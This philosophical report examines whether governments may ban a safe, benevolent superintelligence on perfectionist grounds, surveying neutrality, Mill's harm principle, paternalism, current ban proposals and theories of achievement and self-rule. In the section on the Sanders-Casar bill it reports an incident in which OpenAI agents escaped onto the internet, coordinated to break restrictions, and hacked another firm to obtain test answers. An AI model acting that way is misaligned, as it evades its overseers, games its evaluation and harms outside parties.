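# Perfectionism, liberal neutrality and bans on superintelligence for the sake of the good life

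## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who want governments to prohibit it fear that it would escape human control or kill people. Some think governments should prohibit it even if it were safe and kind, because people living with it would no longer strive, achieve anything of their own or govern themselves. Their opponents answer that such a law would force one disputed idea of a good life on everyone. They disagree about an old question in political philosophy, which is whether the state may forbid something on the ground that people live better without it.

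Suppose a company has learned how to build a benevolent superintelligence. It is safe, no tyrant can seize it, and it serves everyone who asks. Within a few years it would cure cancer and dementia. Parliament then makes building it a crime. The members who vote for the law accept all these facts, but they think people would live worse lives with the machine than without it, even though their bodies would be healthier. Such a law is a good-life ban, meaning a legal prohibition that its defenders justify by claiming that people would live worse lives with superintelligence, even a benevolent one.

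### Why assume a safe machine

Nobody has built such a machine, and the assumption that one could be built serves only to separate one reason for a ban from all the others. If superintelligence might kill everyone, a legislator needs no theory of the good life to vote against it, since almost any idea of the good life requires people to be alive. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Nate Soares wrote a book against building superintelligence, expects that a rush to build it would kill everyone. Yet in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he writes that he and Soares "dream of wonderful transhumanist futures", meaning futures in which technology lifts the limits of the human body and mind. The reasons he gives there count against building superintelligence only while it is dangerous, whereas a good-life ban needs a reason that would still apply if it were safe.

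In this report, a "benevolent" machine is one that does not kill, injure, deceive or rob people, and that reliably helps them with what they ask for. This definition leaves open whether a life with such a machine goes well. If "benevolent" meant that the machine makes people's lives better overall, the defenders of the ban would be wrong by definition.

### Perfectionism about the good and perfectionism about the state

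A conception of the good is a view of what makes a human life worth living. One person finds it in worship, another in mathematics, another in pleasant company and few duties. Reasonable people disagree about this even after honest thought, and many liberal philosophers regard the disagreement as a normal result of freedom. John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, Tahzib (2019) says that much of the modern resistance to government by any one conception of the good comes from this fact.

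People often confuse two doctrines called perfectionism. One is a theory of what is good for human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists in this sense hold that certain activities, states and relationships are good in themselves, rather than because anyone desires or enjoys them. Knowledge, for example, would be good even for someone who never wanted it. Some of these writers follow Aristotle and derive the goods from the development of human nature. Others offer a list of goods, such as friendship or understanding. A defender of the ban who takes the Aristotelian approach must show that effort or self-direction is central to human nature, while one who uses a list must explain why striving belongs on it. Neither version implies that a single way of life is best for everyone. A perfectionist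 can think that a monk and a surgeon both live excellently and that nobody could rank their lives.

The other doctrine, state perfectionism, is the view that the state may promote good ways of life because they are good. Tahzib argues that the state must do so. The means range from a grant to an opera house, to a tax on gambling, to the criminal law, and a ban on superintelligence would be among the most coercive.

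A person can accept perfectionism as a theory of the good and reject it as a view of the state. A devout woman, for example, may believe that a life without worship is a damaged life, even for a neighbour who is content without it, and still vote against every law that would send him to church. She may agree with John Locke, whose argument Clarke (2012) restates in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, that devotion needs inner conviction and force cannot produce it. Or she may think that his soul is none of the government's business. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential recent critics of perfectionist politics similarly grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better than others, but deny that the state may act on this. So a proof that superintelligence would make lives worse would not by itself show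 that the law may forbid it.

### Three senses of neutrality

Those who reject state perfectionism usually say that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good. The word "neutral" is ambiguous here. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes neutrality of justification, of aim and of effect, and a law can be neutral in one sense but not another.

The state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a law is a judgment that one way of life is better or worse than another. A ban on casinos violates it if the legislature's reason is that gambling is a worthless way to spend one's time, but not if the reason is that casinos launder money and that gamblers' children go hungry. Real laws tend to have both kinds of reason behind them, as Clarke observes of the prohibitions on drugs and gambling, so one has to decide which reasons count. Tahzib distinguishes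 a test based on the reasons lawmakers gave in public from a looser one that requires only that a good neutral reason exist, even if nobody ever gave it. The looser test would let a legislature ban superintelligence purely out of attachment to human striving, as long as there was also a sound safety argument for the ban, but the assumption of benevolence rules out that argument.

A government violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful, whatever its deeper reason. Suppose ministers require prayers in public schools. They have no opinion on whether any religion is true, and want more religious children only because they expect them to grow into more peaceable adults. Their justification, civil peace, is neutral, but their aim is not, because they are trying to make religion spread. How far this principle reaches is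 disputed. Tahzib discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer that a school-prayer law is intended to favour religion even if its ultimate purpose is neutral, because favouring religion is the chosen means. Tahzib replies that ministers could intend the prayers without intending that religion should prosper. If the prayers put a whole generation off religion and the country still grew calmer, the ministers would have achieved everything they intended.

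Neutrality of effect is much more demanding. It requires laws to leave all ways of life equally easy to follow. In Patten's example, a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. The many softball players finally have somewhere to play, but there are too few cricketers for a game, so they gain almost nothing from having the same right. Nearly every law has unequal effects of this kind. Even the basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, because people are free to leave. Neutrality of effect also needs a baseline against which to judge whether effects are equal. Equal numbers of followers for every faith would be an odd goal for a government, and today's numbers may be the result of past favouritism. Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as "impracticable", and most writers have followed him, though Tahzib thinks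 that a complete account of neutrality must keep some concern for consequences.

Patten finds all three unsatisfactory. He considers the tests of justification and aim too lax because, as he reads them, a state church would pass both if legislators set it up purely to strengthen public order. He proposes that the state's actions should accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15 per cent and those its rival needs at 25 per cent would fail this test, even if nobody changed their way of life as a result.

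A good-life ban violates neutrality of justification by definition, because its defenders justify it by claiming that one way of living is better than another. The statute's wording is irrelevant, since a parliament that passed the same text out of fear of catastrophe would not have taken sides between conceptions of the good.

### The harm principle and paternalism

John Stuart Mill proposed a different limit on the state in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use its power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason or plead with him, but they may not punish him, either by law or through the pressure of public opinion. Mill did not extend this protection to children or to societies he considered backward, and he let the state compel people to give evidence in court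 or share in the common defence. He counted as a person's own affair whatever affects other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". If adults choose a superintelligence's help knowing what it will do to their lives, Mill's harm principle therefore doesn't support a ban unless their choice harms someone else.

The harm principle, which is easily confused with neutrality, restricts a government's use of force but not its other activities. A ministry that subsidises orchestras because music makes life better violates neutrality of justification, but the grant itself coerces nobody. Mill himself was not neutral about the good. He defended liberty partly because he thought that individuality, living by one's own plan, was an essential part of a good life.

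Mill's principle chiefly rules out paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good because one distrusts their judgment about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it limits someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without their consent, and it is done only because the person doing it believes it will make them better off. Standard examples are laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets or that close a beach when no lifeguard is present, provided lawmakers have no other reason for them.

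Weak paternalists interfere only when people mistake the means to their own ends. They would make a driver wear a seatbelt if he cares more about safety than convenience but fails to act on that preference. Strong paternalists also overrule people's ends, so they would make a rider wear a helmet even if he knows the risk and prefers the wind in his hair. A ban on superintelligence for the sake of the good life would be weak paternalism towards people who want a life of effort and wrongly expect to keep one once superintelligence exists. It would be strong paternalism towards people who know exactly what they would give up and would gladly do so, and that is much harder to defend.

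The ban would also be impure paternalism, in which the law restricts people besides those it protects. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who have accepted the risk. A ban on superintelligence would likewise restrict a few laboratories for the sake of everyone else, so it is mainly the would-be users who could complain of being treated like children. Voters who gladly forbid themselves the machine cannot make that complaint. Nor does it apply to a ban justified by the value of human science and art in themselves. That argument resembles the one for a good-life ban, but it does not depend on how well anyone's life goes.

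### What a ban would protect, and for how long

Defenders of a good-life ban usually want to protect striving, achievement or self-rule, which are separate goods. Striving is effort towards something difficult when the outcome depends on the effort. Achievement is a result that people can credit to themselves, and the achievement gap is the loss of such results when machines do the work. A novelist who spends ten years on a book and never gets it right has striven without achieving her aim, while a gifted runner may break a record without trying very hard. Self-rule is people's control over their own lives and their common institutions, and a pensioner with no projects can have it in full.

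A superintelligence could damage one of these and spare the others. If it cured Alzheimer's disease overnight, the scientists who had given their careers to the problem would lose that achievement, but they could still strive at something else. Self-rule may be lost even if the machine treats people well, because it could still dominate them. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at its own discretion, whether or not it does. A machine that ran every ministry well but could overrule the citizens at will would dominate them even if it never overruled them.

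Bans also differ in how long they are meant to last. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has gathered signatures for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that this is not a ban "in the usual sense". It is a conditional delay, and a machine that everyone knew to be benevolent would meet the safety condition. The US senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but his argument is about the loss of human control. The campaign group Stop AI also wants a permanent ban, mainly on the grounds that no experiment could prove that such a system will stay safe forever.

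A ban for the sake of the good life would tend to be permanent because progress in safety research would not answer its defenders' objection. They might still accept a delay of a generation or so if they thought people could use the time to learn to live well alongside a superintelligence. A delay would also do less harm than a permanent ban, under which people would keep dying of diseases that the machine would have cured.

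### The argument in four premises

The case for a good-life ban fails if any of its four premises is false. The third, state perfectionism, must be stronger than its wording suggests. By itself, it permits the state to promote good lives, perhaps only by grants and persuasion. A ban requires that the state be entitled to use force, even if that means giving up the cures.

1. A benevolent superintelligence would erode striving, achievement and self-rule.
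2. These goods are part of a good life whether or not a person wants them.
3. The state may use force to protect them.
4. Nothing milder than a ban would do.

If all four are true, the state may keep superintelligence even from people who understand it, want it and would harm nobody by using it.

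## What reasons the proposed bans give

Most people who campaign to ban superintelligence argue that nobody could control it. Some add that it would concentrate power or take people's jobs. Very few argue that even a safe and kind superintelligence would make people's lives worse, and none of the main proposals depends on that argument.

If superintelligence were proved safe, the campaigners' fears of death and lost control would no longer be reasons to ban it. Their concerns about justice, such as who holds power and who has an income, could remain, and so could their concern that people would stop doing things for themselves. Only this last concern is a reason to ban superintelligence for the sake of the good life.

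### Safety

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban on safety grounds. He warned in *The AI Ban We Need* (*Time*, 2025) that nobody knows how to control AI far more competent than any human, and that building it could end in extinction. He proposed a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. He urged governments to act before "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026).

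A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, wants the United Kingdom to ban superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join. The reason is again that nobody could control the technology, so it would strip every state of its sovereignty and might wipe out humanity. Most of this argument would fail if people learned to control a superintelligence, though the point about sovereignty might survive, since a state that controlled one could use it to subdue the others.

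*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that fear of AI systems escaping human control also motivates bills in the United States and Britain. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Their main evidence, given in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), is a series of recent accidents. In one, over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios, this happened during a safety exercise, and the agents hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment.

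The ban covers more than these dangers. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence mainly by ability. Their definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore outlaw a benevolent superintelligence, and even a machine only as able as people. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

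Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful to control", but the bill would also ban a machine that people had learned to control. The sponsors may think that no proof of safety could be good enough, which is Stop AI's reason for wanting a permanent ban. Or they may object to any system that humanity "cannot fully control", as Sanders puts it, however well it behaves. That could include a benevolent superintelligence, because a machine can reliably help people without being under their command. A proof of safety would not answer this second objection, because the objection is about self-rule.

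### Power, jobs and liberties

Sanders also objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and says that people throughout the world must decide it. This is a reason of justice, so it would still apply to a perfectly safe machine if five companies owned it and charged what they liked. It would apply less to a benevolent superintelligence, which serves everyone who asks. A legislature worried only about ownership could break up the companies or take the machine into public ownership, so this reason supports a ban only if such measures would fail.

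Jobs are more prominent in an earlier bill by Sanders, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to *Section by Section* (2026), its findings include warnings by industry leaders of "catastrophic consequences". In one, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In another, Elon Musk says that AI and robots will replace all jobs and that "Working will be optional."

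If work became optional, as Musk predicts, it would be a catastrophe for people who lost their wages and had nothing else to live on. A government could prevent that by giving everyone an income. Anyone who still thought optional work was a catastrophe would have to believe that people need to work, or need others to depend on their work, to live well. That would be a good-life reason, but the findings do not distinguish it from the loss of wages.

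The same ambiguity appears in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre thinks AI should remain a tool, and he wants governments to close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and above all to superintelligence. He argues that AI itself would win the present race. It would be a cheaper and faster alternative to people, first in the economy and in decision-making, and would eventually control civilisation.

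Proof of safety would weaken this argument but not defeat it. If the machine harmed nobody but was so good at governing that ministers always took its advice, people would lose much of their collective self-rule even though no machine had seized power. Aguirre compares his proposed limits with those on nuclear weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. Many people would reject eugenics even if it were medically safe, so the comparison with eugenics suggests that safety is not his only concern. But his practical proposals, which include accounting for computing power, strict legal liability and graded safety standards, are mostly ways of managing danger.

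### Where the good life comes in

The best-known call for a ban gives almost no reasons. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is a single sentence that demands a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it, so thousands of people can sign it for different reasons. Hardin's announcement listed the concerns behind the statement: lost jobs, lost liberties, the erosion of dignity and human control, threats to national security, and extinction. Only "dignity" suggests a view of the good life, and it could equally refer to people's rights.

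Some signatories went further. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it "immoral" as well as dangerous, but he meant machines that nobody knows how to control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "turn us all into slop junkies", people hooked on worthless machine-made entertainment. His complaint comes closest to a reason based on the good life, because it would apply even to adults who enjoyed what they watched. But he blamed the advertising business, and a machine built to sell advertisements is unlikely to be benevolent.

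Moore and Gordon-Levitt both want AI tools that help to cure diseases, and Moore wants them "rapidly". The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks superintelligence is unnecessary because controllable tools can bring the benefits. These views make it hard to count the three as defenders of human achievement, because a narrow medical AI that cured dementia by itself would open the same achievement gap as a superintelligence that did so. These signatories object to machines beyond human control, but they seem content to let controllable ones do much of humanity's work.

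*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says more about how people should live. A coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026. It contains 33 principles in five groups. The first principle in the group titled "Protecting the Human Experience" is that AI should not supplant "the foundational relationships that give life meaning", which the declaration lists as family, friendship, faith communities and local connections. That is a claim about the good life, and people who find meaning in solitary work might dispute it.

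The other six principles in the group do not depend on such a claim. They would protect children from exploitation and stunted growth, require tests for effects such as suicidal thoughts, make AI identify itself truthfully, and prohibit using manipulation to addict users. Mill's harm principle allows such rules because it does not apply to children or to consent obtained by deception. Under a principle in another group, AI should "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users. This is close to the worry about striving, but the drafters ask for better design.

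The Declaration lists the prohibition of superintelligence under "Keeping Humans in Charge", next to the principles on off-switches and independent oversight. So it justifies the ban by the need for human control, and applies its reasons about the good life to chatbots, childhood and family life instead.

The signatories have very different ideas of how to live. They include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Progressive Democrats of America. A rabbi, a Catholic priest who teaches bioethics, Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader also signed. At the launch, which Hardin (2026) describes in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Aguirre spoke of harm to children, job losses and power in the hands of a few billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute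 for Family Studies also spoke of workers, but he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" as well. Sharing the wealth from superintelligence and control over it more widely would address much of Aguirre's complaint but little of Toscano's.

This is limited evidence that people agreed on the text for different reasons, because most signatories gave no reasons. Signatories also did not have to accept every principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's printed version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and one of them, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that parts of the text on liability still needed work.

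### "Not yet" and "never"

The Statement and the Declaration both take a "not yet" position, making the end of the ban depend on scientific consensus about safety and on public buy-in. The Statement's wording is slightly stricter, because a ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold could continue after they are met, whereas the Declaration uses "until".

The second condition, public consent, could turn a delay adopted for safety into a good-life ban without any change in its wording. Even if every expert agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, voters could still refuse it because they wanted their children to grow up in a world where human effort counted, and the ban would continue. Neither text restricts the reasons for which the public may refuse, or explains how to measure its consent.

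Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, doubts that the first condition could be met. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. He concludes that such a ban would require an official institution to build one, and that a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control it. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

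One reply is that regulators approve a reactor's design before anyone builds it. They can do so because physicists understand reactors well, but nobody yet understands advanced AI that well. If that knowledge never comes, the delay will become a permanent ban, which none of the delay's supporters argued for.

Others want to slow development without prohibiting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen belong to a group whose plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence to arrive, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

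The "never" position has fewer prominent supporters. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had its rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Its sponsors' summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, although a later Congress could repeal it. Like Stop AI, the sponsors mainly cite danger, so even supporters of a permanent ban do not usually argue for it for the sake of the good life.

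### Whether a ban needs agreement on values

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want campaigners to set aside questions about the good life. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that countries can agree on a ban without agreeing on whose values a superintelligence should have, or even on whether humanity should ever build one. In their view, countries need only agree that building it now would kill everyone. They advise leaders to treat whether to rush ahead and what to do with a safe superintelligence as separate questions, and to deal with the first. They fear that discussing the second makes superintelligence look like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

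Yudkowsky and Soares have a tentative answer to the second question, which they call coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the kind of people they wish to be, and act on that. They add that the superintelligence need not solve every problem in human life, only enough to avoid catastrophe. So if people, on reflection, wanted difficulties of their own, it might leave them many. But Yudkowsky and Soares regard all this as a distraction for now.

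Their argument works for people who share their forecast, but less well if the chance of disaster is, say, one in twenty. A woman with a fatal illness might accept that risk for a cure, while her healthy neighbour, thinking of his grandchildren, might not. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about how to weigh present lives against future ones, which is a disagreement about values but not necessarily about the good life.

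Such an alliance would also come under strain once the danger had passed. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for transhumanist futures, which Toscano would presumably oppose however safe they were. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, endorsed the Declaration. Its preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, but the Future of Life Institute signed that preamble in its own name, so Bourgon need not agree with it. He and Toscano can support the same prohibition today, but if someone proved superintelligence safe, they might well vote differently.

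### The Pope on human dignity

AI is a central moral concern of Pope Leo XIV's papacy, and he discusses it at length in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reports that he called in May for global rules for the industry, and that the Vatican wants binding international limits on the grounds that autonomous warfare and unchecked automation threaten human dignity. Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026) says that Leo was talking about a pause long before the alarm of September 2026. Global rules and a pause both fall short of a permanent ban on superintelligence.

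Catholic teaching on dignity does not obviously lead to such a ban. The Church holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever they can do. A man with advanced dementia has as much dignity as a Nobel laureate. So a machine cannot take away anyone's dignity by being more intelligent, though employers and armies can violate it in how they use machines.

The Church also teaches that people develop through their work and take part in creation through it, which is much closer to the argument for a good-life ban. A Catholic who accepts this teaching has a reason to regret a world in which nobody's work is needed, even if everyone there is healthy and well fed. But the same Catholic might think binding rules on weapons and automation would protect human work well enough.

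## The argument that a benevolent superintelligence would still make lives worse

Several philosophers have tried to explain, without appealing to God or creation, why it matters that people do things for themselves. Most start from achievement. If they are right, someone can lose something valuable when a machine gives her exactly what she was working for, and she can lose it without minding. These two claims correspond to the first two premises of the case for a good-life ban.

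### What makes something an achievement

Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed account in her book *Achievement* (2015). She thinks an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. When a woman swims the English Channel, the process is the swim and the product is her arrival in France. The word "competently" excludes luck. If a laboratory assistant makes a vaccine by accidentally knocking a bottle into a flask, the vaccine is not his achievement, because he had no idea what he was doing. Difficulty depends on how much effort a task takes the person doing it, so climbing a flight of stairs can be an achievement for a man recovering from a stroke. Bradford's notion is stricter than the everyday one. If a gifted runner breaks a record with ease, it is an achievement in her sense only if the years of training count as part of the process.

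She gives a perfectionist explanation of why achievements are good. She argues that reason and will are central human capacities, and that people exercise both when they struggle competently with something hard. So the effort is part of what makes the achievement good.

Thomas Hurka, another perfectionist, compares achievement with knowledge. Knowing a fact involves having a belief that matches the world, and achieving a goal involves making the world match an intention. In both cases, the match must not be due to luck. Hurka values difficulty because hard tasks usually involve long chains of means and ends. A chess player might move a knight to guard a square, in order to protect a pawn that she needs to win an ending thirty moves later. He therefore thinks that even games can be worth playing for their own sake. He borrows Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt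 to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole but would gain nothing by carrying it there.

Neither explanation depends on what anyone wants, so if Bradford or Hurka is right, a gifted woman who would happily spend her life on a sofa is missing something good, as the second premise requires. But their accounts give less support to the first premise. Running a marathon is still an achievement although cars are faster, and people still play chess seriously although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. However, Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, retired three years after losing 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016, because even the best human was no longer the best player.

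### A cure in ten years or in an hour

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who introduced the idea of the achievement gap in 2021, give more weight to the product than Hurka does. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter 2024) lists four things that matter in their theory: how valuable the output is, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and how freely she took it on. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three, even for workers who keep their jobs.

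Suppose a scientist spends ten years finding a cure for a disease that kills 50,000 people a year. Her achievement is enormous by all four measures. The cure saves lives, her experiments led to it, she gave up a decade of evenings and weekends, and nobody forced her. Now suppose she starts the same project in a world where a superintelligence could find the cure in an hour.

If a researcher could ask a superintelligence for a discovery, somebody else would most likely ask before she had ordered her first chemicals, and there would be nothing left for her to find. If she asked it herself, the output would be as valuable as before, but she would have contributed only a question and an hour's wait. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a small case of this kind, in which a friend told an AI model to optimise a speedrun (here, a computer-assisted attempt to finish a video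 game as fast as possible) for a game he had never run. After a couple of days of instructing it, the friend had a world record, but it is hard to say what he had achieved.

Or suppose she refuses to ask the superintelligence, nobody else asks either, and after ten years she finds her cure. She has contributed as much as she would have without superintelligence, with as much effort and sacrifice, so Bradford and Hurka could still call it a fine achievement. But an hour of computing would have saved the half a million people who died in the meantime. Danaher and Nyholm add that effort and sacrifice count towards an achievement only if they are not arbitrary, since nobody earns extra praise by making a job harder than it has to be. Without superintelligence, a cure required her ten years of work. Now they are necessary only if she is to find it herself, and patients suffer most of the harm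 from the delay.

So even if she never uses the machine, it changes her achievement, because other people's lives no longer depend on her effort. According to Scripter, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think that she also loses some of her striving. Once machines do all the work, they argue, people can no longer rationally intend to bring about its valuable results. The scientist could still look for the cure because she enjoys the puzzle, but she could not sensibly do it to save the patients.

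### Whether other achievements could fill the gap

Scripter objects that the achievement gap thesis is ambiguous. It could mean that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work (the weak version) or that it leaves fewer of them overall (the strong version). Only the strong version is a serious worry, and he thinks nobody has established it, because automation also creates achievements. He calls one way it does this "achievement spread". If software learns to diagnose cancer, a few specialists lose their advantage, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can save patients she would once have lost. In an "achievement swap", the machine frees people for other difficult work. An economist told Scripter that software now does the laborious calculations of thirty or forty years ago, so he and his colleagues spend their time designing statistical models, which is also hard and more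 enjoyable. Scripter also doubts that everything machines take over was an achievement. He argues that warehouse workers who must follow a route chosen by an algorithm have lost some control over their day, but that choosing the route was never much of an achievement.

These replies work well for the AI of recent years but mostly fail for a superintelligence, and one of Scripter's own examples shows why. He imagines a woman who heals any illness with a touch, and then a company that gives ordinary people the same power. He grants that their healing might no longer be an achievement, because it would no longer be difficult. He answers that diagnostic software leaves doctors with plenty of other hard work, at least in the near and middle term. A superintelligence would leave them very little. A doctor might switch from diagnosis to comforting the dying, and some patients would surely want a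 human for that, but there is no reason to expect enough such work for everyone.

W. Jared Parmer thinks this whole debate overrates achievements. A philosopher can finish a book on Kant but never finishes doing philosophy. Parmer thinks people find the most meaning in open-ended practices of this kind, such as nursing, teaching, carpentry and friendship, in which they keep revising their standards as they learn. On his view, finishing the book matters because it is part of doing philosophy. By the same reasoning, the scientist who loses her cure has lost one task but can continue the practice of inquiry.

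How reassuring this is depends on the practice. Parmer believes that machines cannot take over the most meaningful work, because they can only follow steps that somebody has defined. That was a reasonable belief about factory robots, but a superintelligence would by assumption outdo people at open-ended inquiry too. The safest practices are those in which it matters who takes part. For example, a machine that keeps a lonely man company does not replace a visit from his brother. Nursing is less safe, because a nurse can keep refining her care only if some patient prefers her to the machine. Games with fixed rules may not occupy a player for a lifetime either. Parmer's example is sudoku, where a player who has mastered every technique can only repeat herself, though nobody has yet exhausted chess in this way.

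Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hasten the end of it. But he worries about automating the rest of life. He thinks this blocks achievement, makes the world harder to understand, distracts, manipulates and dominates people, and turns them into passive recipients of well-being. A benevolent superintelligence would not manipulate anyone by deceit, but it could still leave people passive and bewildered. Danaher considers two remedies, merging with the machines and retreating into virtual worlds, and prefers the second. If Hurka is right about games, some of what people did in those worlds could be real achievement.

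Many writers reply that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in their families, in sport or in politics. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, answers that this assumes people can find meaning anywhere. They build it over many years around particular projects, in societies that honour paid work. A machinist who loses his trade at 55 cannot replace it with choral singing, even if singing is the better activity. This is a good argument that the change would hurt, but it offers limited support for a permanent ban. Scripter applies it only to the transition, before society has learned to live without work, and he accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances. Children who grew up never expecting to have a job would not suffer the same loss. His theory is also a kind of subjectivism, in which a person's projects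 get their meaning from the attachments she has formed. It therefore supports the first premise of the argument for a ban but undermines the second.

### Whether it is good to be needed

In all three versions of the story, the scientist loses the chance to do something difficult that other people need. That may be a loss even to someone who did not want the chance. Suppose two women spend ten years on equally hard problems and enjoy them equally, but one is looking for a cure while the other is working on a puzzle that a friend has already solved and set for her. Many people would say that the first woman had the better ten years, even if the second never wished for anything else. That judgment supports the second premise, although someone who thinks that only experiences matter will not share it.

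But many achievements of this kind are possible only because somebody is in trouble. A firefighter's courage is admirable, but nobody wants more fires in order to have more of it. If dementia disappeared tomorrow, a researcher who wished it back so that she could cure it would have forgotten that she wanted a cure to make patients well. Her life may lack a good it would otherwise have had, but it would be perverse to make anyone ill to provide it.

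This reply is strong for medicine but weaker for much else. Children need teachers and villages need people who can fix a roof, but such needs are not misfortunes, and people often become attached to each other through them. A world in which nobody had to ask a neighbour for help could be worse even if every roof was sound. The best case for the first two premises therefore rests more on ordinary usefulness than on great discoveries, which few people make anyway.

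### Choices that a machine could make better

Losing self-rule is a separate problem, because a machine could make a person's decisions for her and still leave her plenty of difficult things to do. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025) begins with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about a point of law and worked miracles to prove himself right, and eventually a voice from heaven took his side. The sages outvoted him anyway. Rabbi Yoshua told him that the law "is not in heaven", meaning that people must decide it. Samuel asked several people whether they would also overrule a wise and good superintelligence.

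The philosopher Ruth Chang's answer comes from her theory of hard choices. Samuel gives the example of a woman who wants to become a nun but also wants to become a mother. Neither life is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to one, such as a convent with a nicer garden, would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". More information wouldn't reveal the right answer, because there isn't one. The woman has to commit to one life, and by doing so she makes herself the person for whom it is right. Chang thinks people become who they are largely through choices of this kind.

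If Chang is right, a superintelligence could not make such a choice better than the woman herself, however much it knew. It could only recognise that the choice was hard and leave it to her, which is what Chang wants it to do. Chang told Samuel that letting AI make most of our important decisions would be "a terrible idea", because people would lose their skills and their sense of what matters. This prediction about habits would hold for some uses of AI but not others. For example, drivers who always follow the satnav forget the way, but they may learn it better if they look at the map first.

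The machine could also remove a hard choice by changing the circumstances. A woman with five hundred healthy years ahead of her could raise children and then enter a convent, instead of having to choose between them. She would lose an occasion for defining herself, but few women would complain. Even people with very long lives would still have to choose whom to spend them with.

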